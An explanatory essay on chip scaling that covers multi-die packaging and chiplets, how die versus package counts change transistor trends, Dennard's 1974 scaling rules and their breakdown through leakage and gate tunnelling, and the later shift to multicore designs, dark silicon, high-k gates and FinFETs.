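Joining dies gets around the reticle limit and can also save money. If a lithography machine could print Blackwell's two halves as a single die of 1,628 square millimetres, the yield formula would give a yield of 20 percent at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Each half made separately has a yield of 44 percent, and the manufacturer can test the halves before assembly and join only good ones, so the usable share of the silicon more than doubles. Sixteen dies of about 100 square millimetres each would raise that share to 90 percent.

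Small dies designed to work together in a package are called chiplets. They can come from different nodes, so a designer can use the newest node for logic and an older, cheaper one for analog circuits, which hardly shrink anyway. But each chiplet needs extra circuits to communicate with the others, and a failure during assembly can waste several good dies along with expensive memory. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC's assembly yield for its largest packages in volume production is consistently above 98 percent, not counting dies rejected earlier.

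### When two dies behave as one

Whether a package counts as one chip depends on how well its dies communicate. NVIDIA sold two-die products long before Blackwell. Its K80 board carried two GPUs, but they were connected by a relatively slow switch on the board (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Sun and colleagues counted only one of the K80's GPUs in their data, but they counted several dies in one package as a single chip, reasoning that a programmer can usually ignore the boundaries between them.

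Blackwell comes close to meeting that standard for bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. The link between its dies carries 10 terabytes per second (TB/s). SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* points out that NVIDIA adds the two directions together in such figures, so about 5 TB/s can flow each way. The package's memory supplies 8 TB/s in total. If half of it is attached to each die, one die can read the other's memory at the full 4 TB/s without overloading the link. The link is also coherent, meaning both dies see the same current value at every memory address, so software can treat the memory as a single pool.

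NVLink, the connection between separate Blackwell packages, is much slower, carrying 1.8 TB/s in total. That is 0.9 TB/s each way, about a ninth of the package's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA nevertheless describes a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs as a system that "acts as a massive GPU". The description fits some programs better than others. Programmers have to choose how to divide an AI model among the GPUs in a rack, which they would not have to do on a single chip. Tirumala and Wong list several ways to divide it, and the best one depends on how quickly each user needs an answer.

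However wide the link, a program that needs one result before it can request the next may spend most of its time waiting because of latency, the delay before data arrives. Tirumala and Wong explain that NVIDIA builds each die up to the reticle limit because communication within a die has the lowest latency and the best energy efficiency. By the same reasoning, sending data to the second die should take longer and use more energy. They describe the link as "no compromise" but give no figure for its latency.

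They also say the link uses little energy per bit, again without giving a number. At ten terabytes per second, or 80 trillion bits per second, each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) spent per bit adds 80 watts when the link is fully loaded. Longer wires take more energy to drive, so dies that exchange this much data have to sit side by side.

NVIDIA has been inconsistent about what counts as one GPU. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had been wrong to call the two-die Blackwell package one GPU, according to the transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. NVIDIA would instead count each die as a GPU, so the coming Rubin rack would be called NVL144, although it had the same 72 packages as the Blackwell NVL72. NVIDIA went back to "NVL72" in January 2026, according to Lockwood's notes on Rubin. For the same hardware, the first change would have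 halved performance "per GPU" and the second would have doubled it.

### Larger packages and whole wafers

TSMC expects packages to grow much faster than transistor density. Its main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a layer that contains the wiring between them. This wiring is coarser than a processor's, and TSMC can make an interposer larger than one exposure field. The company states its size in reticles, or multiples of about 858 square millimetres. TSMC gave most of the plan below in April 2026, and SemiWiki (2026) adds the memory figure for the wafer-sized system, SoW-X:

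| Product | Production | Size in reticles | Approximate area | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | now | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² | not given |
| CoWoS | 2028 | 14 | 12,000 mm² | about 10 large processor dies, 20 HBM stacks |
| SoW-X | 2029 | 40 | 34,000 mm² | 64 HBM stacks |

Memory takes up part of the area, so the number of reticles differs from the number of processor dies. Growth from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028 would mean that the area doubles about every year and a half, whereas logic density takes about ten years to double on TSMC's current plans.

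Customers may not fill such large packages as soon as TSMC can make them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* describes NVIDIA's March 2026 showing of Rubin Ultra, a GPU planned for 2027, with four processor dies and a terabyte of memory. Weeks later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report that production planning still assumed two dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* cites SemiAnalysis's claim that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die version because it would be too hard to manufacture. These reports are unofficial, but four dies of nearly the maximum size are difficult to connect and cool, and a package with ten would be harder.

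A wafer-scale processor avoids assembly by leaving the dies on the wafer. The WSE-3, which the American company Cerebras released in 2024, is 215 millimetres square and has four trillion transistors. Its area of 46,225 square millimetres equals about 54 exposure fields. The lithography machine still prints one field at a time, but TSMC adds wires across the strips where a saw would normally separate the dies.

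At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a processor of this size would have about 46 defects on average, and the chance of one having none would be e^(−46), or about one in a hundred billion billion. Cerebras therefore uses the same remedy as NVIDIA on a larger scale. The processor has hundreds of thousands of very small cores, some of them spare, and its wiring can route data around the faulty ones. TSMC's SoW-X is also the size of a wafer, but it extends the CoWoS method of assembling separate dies, which manufacturers can test before assembly.

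### What counts as one chip changes the trend

A chart of transistors per chip can show very different rates of progress for the same products. The table compares NVIDIA's GPUs by the die and by the package, leaving out memory:

| Unit counted | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Doubling time since the V100 | Doubling time since the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 21.1 billion | 80 billion | 168 billion | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |
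| Processor dies in one package | 21.1 billion | 80 billion | 336 billion | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |

Since the H100, the number of transistors per package has doubled slightly faster than every two years, while the number per die has taken almost four years to double. The package count doubled about twice in those four years, once entirely by adding a second die. To repeat this over the next four years, NVIDIA would need four dies per package and another doubling of the transistors on each die. The 14-reticle package could raise the count even faster. With ten of Rubin's present dies, it would hold 1.7 trillion transistors, five times as many as Rubin, without any improvement in the transistors.

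Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* counts another 2.5 trillion transistors in Rubin's memory, which would bring the package to 2.8 trillion. The number is plausible because HBM is a form of DRAM, which uses one transistor per bit, and Rubin's 288 gigabytes are about 2.3 trillion bits. The V100's 21.1 billion transistors don't include the HBM in its package, so comparing that figure with Rubin's 2.8 trillion would greatly exaggerate the growth.

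Counting transistors per die also leaves some discontinuities. A wafer-scale processor is a single piece of silicon, and the first one from Cerebras, in 2019, had 1.2 trillion transistors when NVIDIA's largest GPU had 21.1 billion. On a chart of the largest die, it adds nearly six doublings, or almost twelve years of growth at the usual pace of one doubling every two years.

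## Dennard scaling: how shrinking once kept power density constant

A chip with twice the silicon draws about twice the power. Under Dennard scaling, manufacturers could instead shrink transistors to fit more of them in the same area without raising the power density (watts per unit of die area). Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rules in the early 1970s.

### A memory five times smaller

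In 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip to fill the gap between main memory, which was fast but expensive, and magnetic disks, which were cheap but slow. The target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times cheaper than main memory, according to *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) by Dale Critchlow, who ran the department that took on the job. To meet the target, the engineers had to shrink their circuit dimensions from about 5 micrometres to 1.

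The circuits used MOSFETs (metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistors), the type found in processors today. A thin layer of insulating oxide separates the gate from the silicon below. When the gate voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, it attracts enough charge to form a conducting channel between the source and the drain. Manufacturers control the silicon's behaviour by doping it with small amounts of other elements.

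Shortening only the channel did not work because the gate began to lose control of the current. The source and drain are surrounded by depletion regions, which contain almost no mobile charge. Dennard (1981) recalled that when the channel was shorter than about 4 micrometres, these regions began to merge and the threshold voltage dropped sharply.

Critchlow and Dennard decided to scale down a transistor they already understood and keep the electric field inside it constant, because a stronger field could have damaged the thin oxide. Within days, Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had derived the scaling rules. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report on scaling principles for field-effect transistors, so the general idea had a precedent. Dennard's audience at a 1972 conference was still sceptical, and many laughed when he said the oxide had to be only 20 nanometres thick.

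### The scaling rules

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, used a single scaling factor, κ (kappa), which is greater than 1:

- Divide all lengths by κ, including the length and width of the channel, the thickness of the oxide and the dimensions of the wires.
- Divide all voltages by κ, including the threshold voltage.
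- Multiply the concentration of doping atoms by κ.

Their example used κ = 5:

| | Original transistor | Scaled transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Channel length | 5 µm | 1 µm |
| Oxide thickness | 100 nm | 20 nm |
| Highest drain voltage | about 15 V | 3 V |
| Threshold voltage | about 2 V | 0.4 V |
| Doping atoms per cm³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 25 × 10¹⁵ |

The extra doping keeps the depletion regions in proportion to the rest of the transistor. Their width varies roughly with the square root of the ratio of voltage to doping, so dividing the voltage by κ and multiplying the doping by κ makes them κ times narrower.

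To test the rules, the group built transistors of both kinds and measured their current at a range of voltages. The smaller transistor's curves looked almost the same as the larger one's when its voltage and current scales were reduced by a factor of five. The group thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they did not know the channel lengths precisely. Measurements on larger devices showed that charge moved about 10 percent less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

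The transistor that Dennard and his colleagues finally recommended did not follow the scaling rules exactly. They controlled the doping at each depth with ion implantation, which fires doping atoms into the silicon. This allowed a 35-nanometre oxide, which was easier to make, and a supply of 4 volts instead of 3. They expected about the same speed and power as from an exactly scaled transistor.

### Why power density stays constant

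The electric field is voltage divided by distance. Voltage and distance both fall by a factor of κ, so the field is unchanged and charge moves through the channel at the same speed.

The current through a transistor that is switched on follows the relation

current ∝ (channel width / channel length) × voltage² / oxide thickness

The ratio of the transistor's width to its length stays the same. The voltage term lowers the current by a factor of κ², but the thinner oxide raises it by a factor of κ because a closer gate attracts more charge per volt, so the current falls by a factor of κ overall.

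Capacitance is the charge needed to change a voltage by one volt. It is proportional to the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the oxide. The area falls by a factor of κ² and the thickness by a factor of κ, so the capacitance falls by a factor of κ.

A logic gate switches the next one by charging or discharging its capacitance. The time this takes is the charge to be moved divided by the current:

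delay ∝ capacitance × voltage / current = (1/κ) × (1/κ) / (1/κ) = 1/κ

The smaller circuit is κ times as fast. Its power is voltage times current, which falls by κ². Its area also falls by κ², so κ² times as many circuits fit in the same space:

power density ∝ circuits per unit area × power per circuit = κ² × (1/κ²) = 1

The energy of one switching event is the circuit's power multiplied by its delay. It falls by κ² × κ, or κ³.

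Dennard's group worked with circuits that could draw power even when their outputs were not changing. By the mid-1980s most processor designers had moved to CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor), which combines two opposite types of transistor so that a logic gate draws almost no power except when its output changes. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimates that this reduced the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30. In CMOS, power density also depends on the clock rate. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the calculation:

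power density ∝ gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage²

= κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ²) = 1

Power density stays constant, as in the 1974 result, as long as the clock rate rises no faster than the transistors' speed. Voltage has the largest effect on energy because energy depends on the square of the voltage. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have continued for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat from ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

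### One generation at κ = 1.4

A new process node typically had a κ of about 1.4, which corresponds to the usual 30 percent cut in lengths. The last column of the table applies the same shrink without lowering the voltage, using the idealised constant-voltage rules that Critchlow gives for comparison:

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | At κ = 1.4 | At κ = 1.4 with constant voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
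| Transistors per mm² | κ² | 1.96× | 1.96× |
| Speed | κ | 1.4× | 1.96× |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51× | 1.4× |
| Power density | 1 | 1× | 2.74× |
| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.36× | 0.71× |

Suppose a processor of 100 square millimetres has 10 million transistors, runs at 200 megahertz and draws 20 watts. Its manufacturer could move the same design to the next generation and get a chip of 51 square millimetres that runs at 280 megahertz on about 10 watts. Or it could fill the original area with 19.6 million transistors, also running at 280 megahertz. That chip would still draw only 20 watts and could perform 2.7 times as many switching events per second as the original.

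With the voltage unchanged, the full-sized chip could in theory run at 392 megahertz, but it would draw 55 watts. The electric field in its transistors would also be 1.4 times as strong. Real transistors gain less speed than this, because charge in a strong field approaches a maximum velocity.

Because the gains compound, five generations at κ = 1.4 make density 29 times as high and transistors 5.4 times as fast, and allow about 156 times as many switching events per joule.

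### Wires and leakage

Dennard and colleagues identified two parts of a chip's behaviour that do not improve in this way. The first is the speed of its wires. Dividing all of a wire's dimensions by κ divides its cross-section by κ² but its length only by κ, so its resistance rises by a factor of κ. Its capacitance falls by the same factor. A signal's travel time along the wire depends on resistance times capacitance, so it does not change. Since the transistors are κ times as fast, this delay takes up a larger share of each clock cycle.

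Wires that cross the whole chip scale worse, because they do not get shorter when the die stays the same size. According to the formulas in Kogge's *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design* (2011), the delay of such a wire rises by a factor of κ² each generation, so it roughly doubles at κ = 1.4. Designers can reduce the delay by adding amplifying circuits along the wire, but it still grows with each generation.

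As wires get thinner, the voltage lost along them also stays the same while the supply voltage falls, which leaves less for the transistors. The current per unit of cross-section rises by a factor of κ, which the authors warned could make wires less reliable. They suggested wider power lines. Critchlow lists later remedies, including wires taller than the scaling rules prescribe, extra layers with thick wires for long distances, and copper in place of more resistive metal.

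The other exception is leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off. Below the threshold voltage, the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage drops instead of stopping abruptly, and the steepness of the fall depends on temperature rather than on the transistor's size. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts makes a switched-off transistor leak about ten times as much, according to the National Research Council.

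Scaling therefore increases leakage very quickly. If the threshold is 0.8 volts, which the council describes as once typical, one generation at κ = 1.4 lowers it to 0.57 volts. This 0.23-volt drop multiplies the leakage by about 200. For a long time this hardly mattered, because the leakage current was so small to begin with.

In 1974 Dennard and his colleagues were mainly worried about dynamic memory, which stores a bit as charge and loses it if the transistor leaks. In principle, they could have restored the scaling by also dividing the absolute temperature by κ. For κ = 5, this would have meant cooling the chip from about 300 kelvins to 60. But charge moves more easily in cold silicon, so the current would no longer have followed the scaling rules. They concluded that chips working at room temperature had to accept the exception. Decades later, this exception stopped designers from lowering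 voltages in step with dimensions.

### Density as a proxy for everything else

Under Dennard's rules, density, speed and energy all depend on κ, so knowing the change in one is enough to calculate the others. If density rises by a factor *r*, then κ is the square root of *r*, and

speed rises by *r*^(1/2)

energy per switching event falls by *r*^(3/2)

When density doubles, transistors thus become 41 percent faster and use 65 percent less energy each time they switch. They also become cheaper if silicon still costs the same per unit area. Dennard's rules don't include this condition, but the National Research Council assumed it in its account of the period. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues summed up the benefits engineers had come to expect as "faster, lower energy, and cheaper gates" in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. As long as these benefits came together, it made little difference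 which one a manufacturer reported, because the node with the densest transistors would normally also have had the fastest, cheapest and most efficient ones.

Bohr (2007), in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, called the rules a roadmap for the industry, but chip makers followed them only loosely. From the mid-1970s to the late 1980s, they kept the supply at 5 volts, mostly so that new chips would work with existing ones. During those years, speed rose more and energy savings were smaller than the gain in density would suggest. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that over the longer run voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of channel length. At that rate, the square of the voltage falls by a factor of κ instead of κ², and power density rises by a factor of κ in each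 generation.

Critchlow's figures give a rough check on density as a measure of speed. Over about 25 years, the number of transistors on a chip rose 1,600-fold. Even if all of that growth had come from density, transistors would be only 40 times as fast under Dennard's rules. Critchlow estimated that they had become about 100 times as fast, and the years when supply voltage stayed at 5 volts probably explain part of the difference. Clock rates rose 3,000-fold because designers also improved the circuits and the organisation of the processor. Horowitz (2014) similarly found that performance had grown more than 3,000-fold since the mid-1980s, while logic gates had become 100 times as fast.

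The faster clocks also made chips hotter. Designers had divided the work into shorter steps, so signals passed through fewer logic gates between clock ticks. Horowitz and colleagues found that the clock rate had roughly doubled with each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. In the CMOS formula, that alone multiplies power density by 2/1.4, a 43 percent increase per generation, even if the voltage falls exactly as Dennard prescribed. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, the power density of microprocessors rose about 30-fold. In those years, transistor density therefore indicated transistor speed reasonably well but did not reliably indicate a finished chip's heat.

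## Why Dennard scaling broke down and what followed

Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. By the early 2000s chip makers could no longer follow this rule, because each cut in the threshold multiplied the leakage current. The supply voltage stopped falling at around one volt, and from then on denser chips also gave off more heat per square millimetre.

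### How low can the threshold go?

Heat gives the electrons in a transistor a spread of energies. A switched-off transistor has an energy barrier between its source and drain, and a few electrons always have enough energy to cross it. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises:

leakage ∝ e^(−threshold voltage / (*n* × *kT*/*q*))

Here *T* is the absolute temperature, *q* is the charge of an electron and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The factor *n* is 1 if the gate controls the barrier perfectly and greater than 1 in real transistors. At room temperature *kT*/*q* is about 26 millivolts, regardless of the transistor's size.

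A tenfold change in current therefore takes at least ln 10 × 26, or 60, millivolts of gate voltage. Real transistors need more. Horowitz and colleagues put a hundredfold change in leakage at roughly 160 millivolts, which is 80 for each factor of ten, and in their 2006 paper Dennard and colleagues gave about 100 for a hot chip. The table shows leakage as a share of the current at the threshold, before and after a designer lowers the threshold by 100 millivolts:

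| Millivolts per tenfold change | Leakage at a 300 mV threshold | Leakage at a 200 mV threshold | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (ideal) | 1/100,000 | 1/2,200 | 46-fold |
| 80 | 1/5,600 | 1/320 | 18-fold |
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 10-fold |

The ideal transistor has the largest increase only because it leaks so little to begin with.

Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage, but the current through a switched-on transistor depends on the difference between the two. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.5 reduces that difference from 0.7 volts to 0.2, which makes the circuit much slower.

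Horowitz and colleagues looked for the supply and threshold voltages that minimize energy at a given speed. For a simple "90nm" circuit at 80 °C, the best threshold was 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply, 189 millivolts with a 0.7-volt supply and 321 millivolts with a 0.55-volt supply. The best threshold therefore rose as the supply fell, whereas Dennard's rule lowers both together. At the optimum, leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power, so the high leakage of fast chips in that period was partly deliberate.

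Dennard and colleagues concluded that fast "90nm" chips, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, had already reached this optimum. Lowering both voltages at the next node would have raised the total power needed for the same performance.

Differences between supposedly identical transistors make low voltages even harder to use. According to the same paper, manufacturing variation changes leakage by a factor of ten, equivalent to a difference of about 100 millivolts in threshold voltage. The manufacturer has to set the threshold voltage high enough for the leakiest chips and the supply voltage high enough for the slowest. Without this variation, a chip could run at the same speed on half the energy per operation.

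Variation in threshold voltage within a chip also raises its total leakage. Suppose half the transistors have thresholds 50 millivolts too low and the other half 50 millivolts too high. If leakage rises tenfold for each 100-millivolt drop in threshold, the first half leak 3.2 times as much as intended and the second half 0.3 times, so the chip leaks 1.7 times as much as intended. In SRAM, random differences among a cell's six transistors can make the cell unreliable at low voltage.

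### Tunnelling through the gate oxide

The gate oxide, which Dennard's rules make thinner in each generation, reached its own limit at about the same time. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) reports that Intel's gate oxide was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms, by 2003.

At that thickness, electrons can tunnel through the oxide. An electron behaves partly as a wave that gives the probability of finding it in each place. If the wave extends past a thin barrier, the electron may appear on the other side even though it lacks the energy to get over the barrier. Bohr and colleagues report that the resulting leakage current first became noticeable in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as strong in processors made two years later. Unlike leakage between source and drain, this current flows through the gate itself, and raising the threshold voltage does not stop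 it.

Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr had predicted this limit in *MOS Scaling* when gates were still about 100 nanometres long, warning that tunnelling would make silicon dioxide too leaky. Intel left the oxide at 1.2 nanometres for both its "90nm" and "65nm" nodes. Dennard's rules for voltage and oxide thickness had now both failed, although manufacturers could still print smaller transistors.

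### The scaling rules at a fixed voltage

If voltage stays fixed, the voltage-squared factor in the CMOS formula for power density is 1 instead of 1/κ². Power density is proportional to gates per unit area × capacitance per gate × clock rate × voltage squared, so if the clock rate still rises by a factor of κ, power density rises by a factor of κ² × (1/κ) × κ × 1 = κ². If the clock rate stays the same, power density rises by a factor of κ² × (1/κ) × 1 × 1 = κ.

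Critchlow's idealised constant-voltage rules give κ³ because they assume that transistors become κ² times as fast. Dennard and colleagues assumed in 2006 that speed rises only by κ, which is closer to how real transistors behave. For one generation at κ = 1.4, the three cases compare as follows:

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
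| Transistors per mm² | 1.96× | 1.96× | 1.96× |
| Clock rate | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1× |
| Energy per switching event | 0.36× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Power per transistor | 0.51× | 1× | 0.71× |
| Power density | 1× | 1.96× | 1.4× |

If voltage and die size stayed fixed for five generations, a chip that began at 100 watts would draw about 540 watts at the same clock speed and 2,900 watts at a faster one. The current density in its wires would rise as fast as the power density. High current density can eventually destroy a wire, because a dense enough current carries metal atoms along with it.

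Voltage kept falling, but more slowly. Kogge estimates that it was proportional to feature size to the power 0.7 before 2004 and to the power 0.2 afterwards. With feature size shrinking and clock rates rising by a factor of κ = 1.4 per generation, power density grew by 22 percent per generation before 2004 and would have grown by 71 percent afterwards. With constant clock rates, the later figure is also 22 percent. Designers who stopped raising clock rates therefore only returned power density to its earlier rate of growth, on chips that were already hot.

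### From faster clocks to more cores

Chip makers had already departed from Dennard's rules by keeping the supply at 5 volts as features shrank. Horowitz and colleagues trace this practice through four generations, from 2-micrometre features in the early 1980s to 0.5-micrometre features in the mid-1990s. By the κ² rule, a fourfold shrink at a fixed voltage can raise power density 16-fold, but switching to CMOS saved enough power to offset much of that increase.

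The supply voltage then fell at about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to 1.3 at 0.13. This was close to Dennard's rule for voltage and lasted until about the "130nm" node. At the same rate, the voltage would have reached 0.45 volts at 45 nanometres. But Kogge, using figures from a 2013 industry roadmap, gives 1.1 volts for 2005, 1.0 for 2010 and a projected 0.7 for 2024.

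In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, a planned version of the Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that a spokesperson described the decision as a way to speed up work on dual-core chips. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked it to problems with power consumption and with making high-frequency processors on the "90nm" process. A New York Times story later in the same month, summarised in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), reported that Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and quoted IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying "Classical scaling is dead".

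Intel later also dropped its promised 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and planned a 3.8-gigahertz chip with twice the cache instead, according to *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*, a news story copied to a Vegas Creative Software user forum. Clock rates have stayed near 4 gigahertz, although some processors go higher for short periods. If clock rates had kept doubling every two years from 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, they would have reached about 3,900 gigahertz by 2024.

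Chip makers used the additional transistors for more cores. A core is a complete processor that can run its own sequence of instructions, and two slower cores can do the work of one fast core on less power. If one core needs 1 volt at full speed, two cores at half the clock rate might need only 0.8 volts. Switching power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, so the pair would draw 64 percent as much power as the single core (2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64).

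The saving is largest for chips designed to run at high speeds. In the circuit that Horowitz and colleagues analysed, a small increase in speed required about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. But the threshold voltage limits this method, because circuits slow down sharply as the supply voltage approaches it.

Dennard and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a small reduction in voltage from "65nm" to "32nm" would allow four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each 32 percent faster. Computing capacity would rise 5.3 times, compared with 8 times under Dennard scaling. The estimate assumed that engineers would solve the problem of variation between transistors.

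Software also has to divide its work among the cores. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program can run in parallel on *N* equal cores,

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

Faster clocks had sped up nearly every program without any change to the software, but more cores helped only some programs, so transistor count became a poorer guide to speed. Even a program that is 90 percent parallel runs only 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, and no number of cores can make it run more than 10 times as fast.

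### Dark silicon

If power density rises with every generation, a chip with a fixed area and a fixed power limit eventually cannot run all its transistors at full speed. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off. If voltage and clock rate stayed constant, only 19 percent of the chip could run after five generations.

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues made a more detailed forecast for the nodes from 45nm to 8nm. They started from a four-core Intel Nehalem processor, whose cores together had a power budget of 125 watts and an area of 111 square millimetres, and held both constant. They used data from real processors to find the best available trade-offs between a core's speed, area and power. For each node, they then added cores until the chip ran out of power or area, or until doubling the number of cores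 raised performance by less than 10 percent. They counted any unused core area as dark.

In one of their examples, a chip runs out of power before it runs out of area. Each core of an existing Intel processor drew 15.6 watts and covered 22.3 square millimetres at "45nm". On the industry roadmap's projections, the same core at "8nm" would draw 1.88 watts and cover 0.71 square millimetres, so its area would shrink 31-fold but its power only about eightfold. About 156 such cores would fit into the available area, but 125 watts would power only 67 of them, leaving 57 percent of the area dark.

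Across 12 benchmark programs written for parallel computers, the roadmap's projections implied that 21 percent of the chip would be dark at "22nm" and more than half at "8nm". Performance would rise 7.9-fold on average by 2024, compared with 32-fold if it doubled in each of the five generations. A more cautious set of projections gave a 3.7-fold rise.

These dark fractions reflect limited parallelism as well as heat. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues raised the power budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than ten times as fast, because they had too little parallel work. Much of the dark area was therefore silicon these programs could not use even with enough power. For ray tracing, a graphics task that divides easily, the best design at "8nm" had 4,864 small cores and left only 8 percent of the area dark. The forecast was thus much worse for general-purpose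 processors than for chips that run highly parallel programs, such as GPUs.

Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar objected in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011) that dark silicon was a poor design choice. A designer can stay within a power limit by slowing all the cores instead of switching some off. Halving every core's clock rate halves the switching power, and any reduction in voltage saves more. Manufacturers can also use a denser node to make a smaller, cheaper die instead of fitting more transistors into the same area.

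The cautious projections were closer on clock rates. They implied that a 3.2-gigahertz Nehalem core would reach 4.3 gigahertz at "8nm", while the roadmap's projections implied about 12 gigahertz.

The fixed power budget was a less realistic assumption. Rob Aitken of the processor designer Arm said in Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon* that even mobile chips draw more power than they did 15 years earlier. Better batteries supply the extra power, and larger areas help spread the heat. The biggest data-centre chips now draw far more than 125 watts.

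Because a chip's transistors could no longer all run at once, designers also added blocks specialised for tasks such as video or image processing and switched each one on only when a program needed it. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) reports that such blocks make some applications 10 to 1,000 times as energy-efficient, though the energy used by memory limits the benefit. Phone processors now consist largely of these blocks. Dark silicon is therefore common, but it is mostly specialised circuits designed to stay off until needed, rather than identical cores that the chip cannot power.

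Silicon can also sit idle for lack of data, which a higher power limit would not fix. Nick Ni of the chip maker AMD told Semiconductor Engineering that real neural networks often use well under 40 percent of an AI system's computing capacity because data does not arrive fast enough.

### New materials and new transistor shapes

Some engineers reject the idea that scaling ended. In *Moore's Law in the innovation era* (Bohr, 2011), Intel's Mark Bohr argued that the "traditional scaling era" had given way to an "innovation era", in which new materials, transistors and processor designs kept improving chips. He dated the change to the early 1990s, although his 2007 article put the end of oxide thinning a decade later.

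Part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" means. Transistors kept getting smaller and better, as Bohr maintained. But under Dennard scaling, power density was also supposed to stay constant as transistors shrank, and the techniques that replaced it achieved this for at most one generation at a time.

One of the first replacements was strained silicon. Manufacturers stretch or squeeze the crystal in the channel so that charge moves through it more easily. This raises the current, and therefore the speed, without a shorter channel or a thinner oxide. Dennard and colleagues noted in 2006 that some recent gains in speed had come from strain rather than shrinking. But strain does not change *kT*/*q*, so leakage still depends on threshold voltage in the same way.

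The next change reduced tunnelling. A material's dielectric constant, *k* (not Boltzmann's constant), measures how strongly it concentrates an electric field. An insulator with twice the *k* of silicon dioxide can be twice as thick and still give the gate the same control over the channel. In 2007 Intel introduced a "high-k" insulator based on hafnium. Vibrations in the new material slowed the electrons in the channel, so Intel also replaced the silicon gate with a metal one, whose more densely packed electrons screen the channel from the vibrations.

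Bohr and colleagues reported that the combination cut leakage through the gate by more than a factor of ten. It also let the manufacturer choose either 25 percent more current at the same source-to-drain leakage or less than a fifth of that leakage at the same current. High-k gates thus made it possible to increase the gate's control again. But a better insulator could not remove the trade-off between current and source-to-drain leakage. In earlier generations, a gain of about 30 percent in current had come with a threefold increase in that leakage.

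FinFETs improved the trade-off between threshold voltage and leakage. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above, and in a short channel the drain's electric field can weaken the barrier from the side. A FinFET's gate covers three sides of the fin, which shields the channel better and brings *n* closer to 1. Drew Wingard of the chip-design company Sonics estimated in Semiconductor Engineering's *FinFET Scaling Reaches Thermal Limit* that leakage fell almost tenfold at a given threshold. At 80 millivolts per factor of ten, a designer could instead lower the threshold by about 80 millivolts without increasing leakage. Wingard called it "a one-time gain" because leakage rises again as the gates get shorter.

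Lower leakage did not keep power density constant either. According to Semiconductor Engineering, each transistor used less power in Intel's first generation of FinFETs, but power density rose because transistor density increased by more than power per transistor fell. Intel claimed that its "14nm" node of 2014 reduced power as much as it reduced size, which would have kept power density constant for that step. Heat also escapes less easily from a narrow fin than from a flat transistor. A hotter transistor leaks more, and leakage produces more heat, so poor cooling cancels some of the reduction in leakage.

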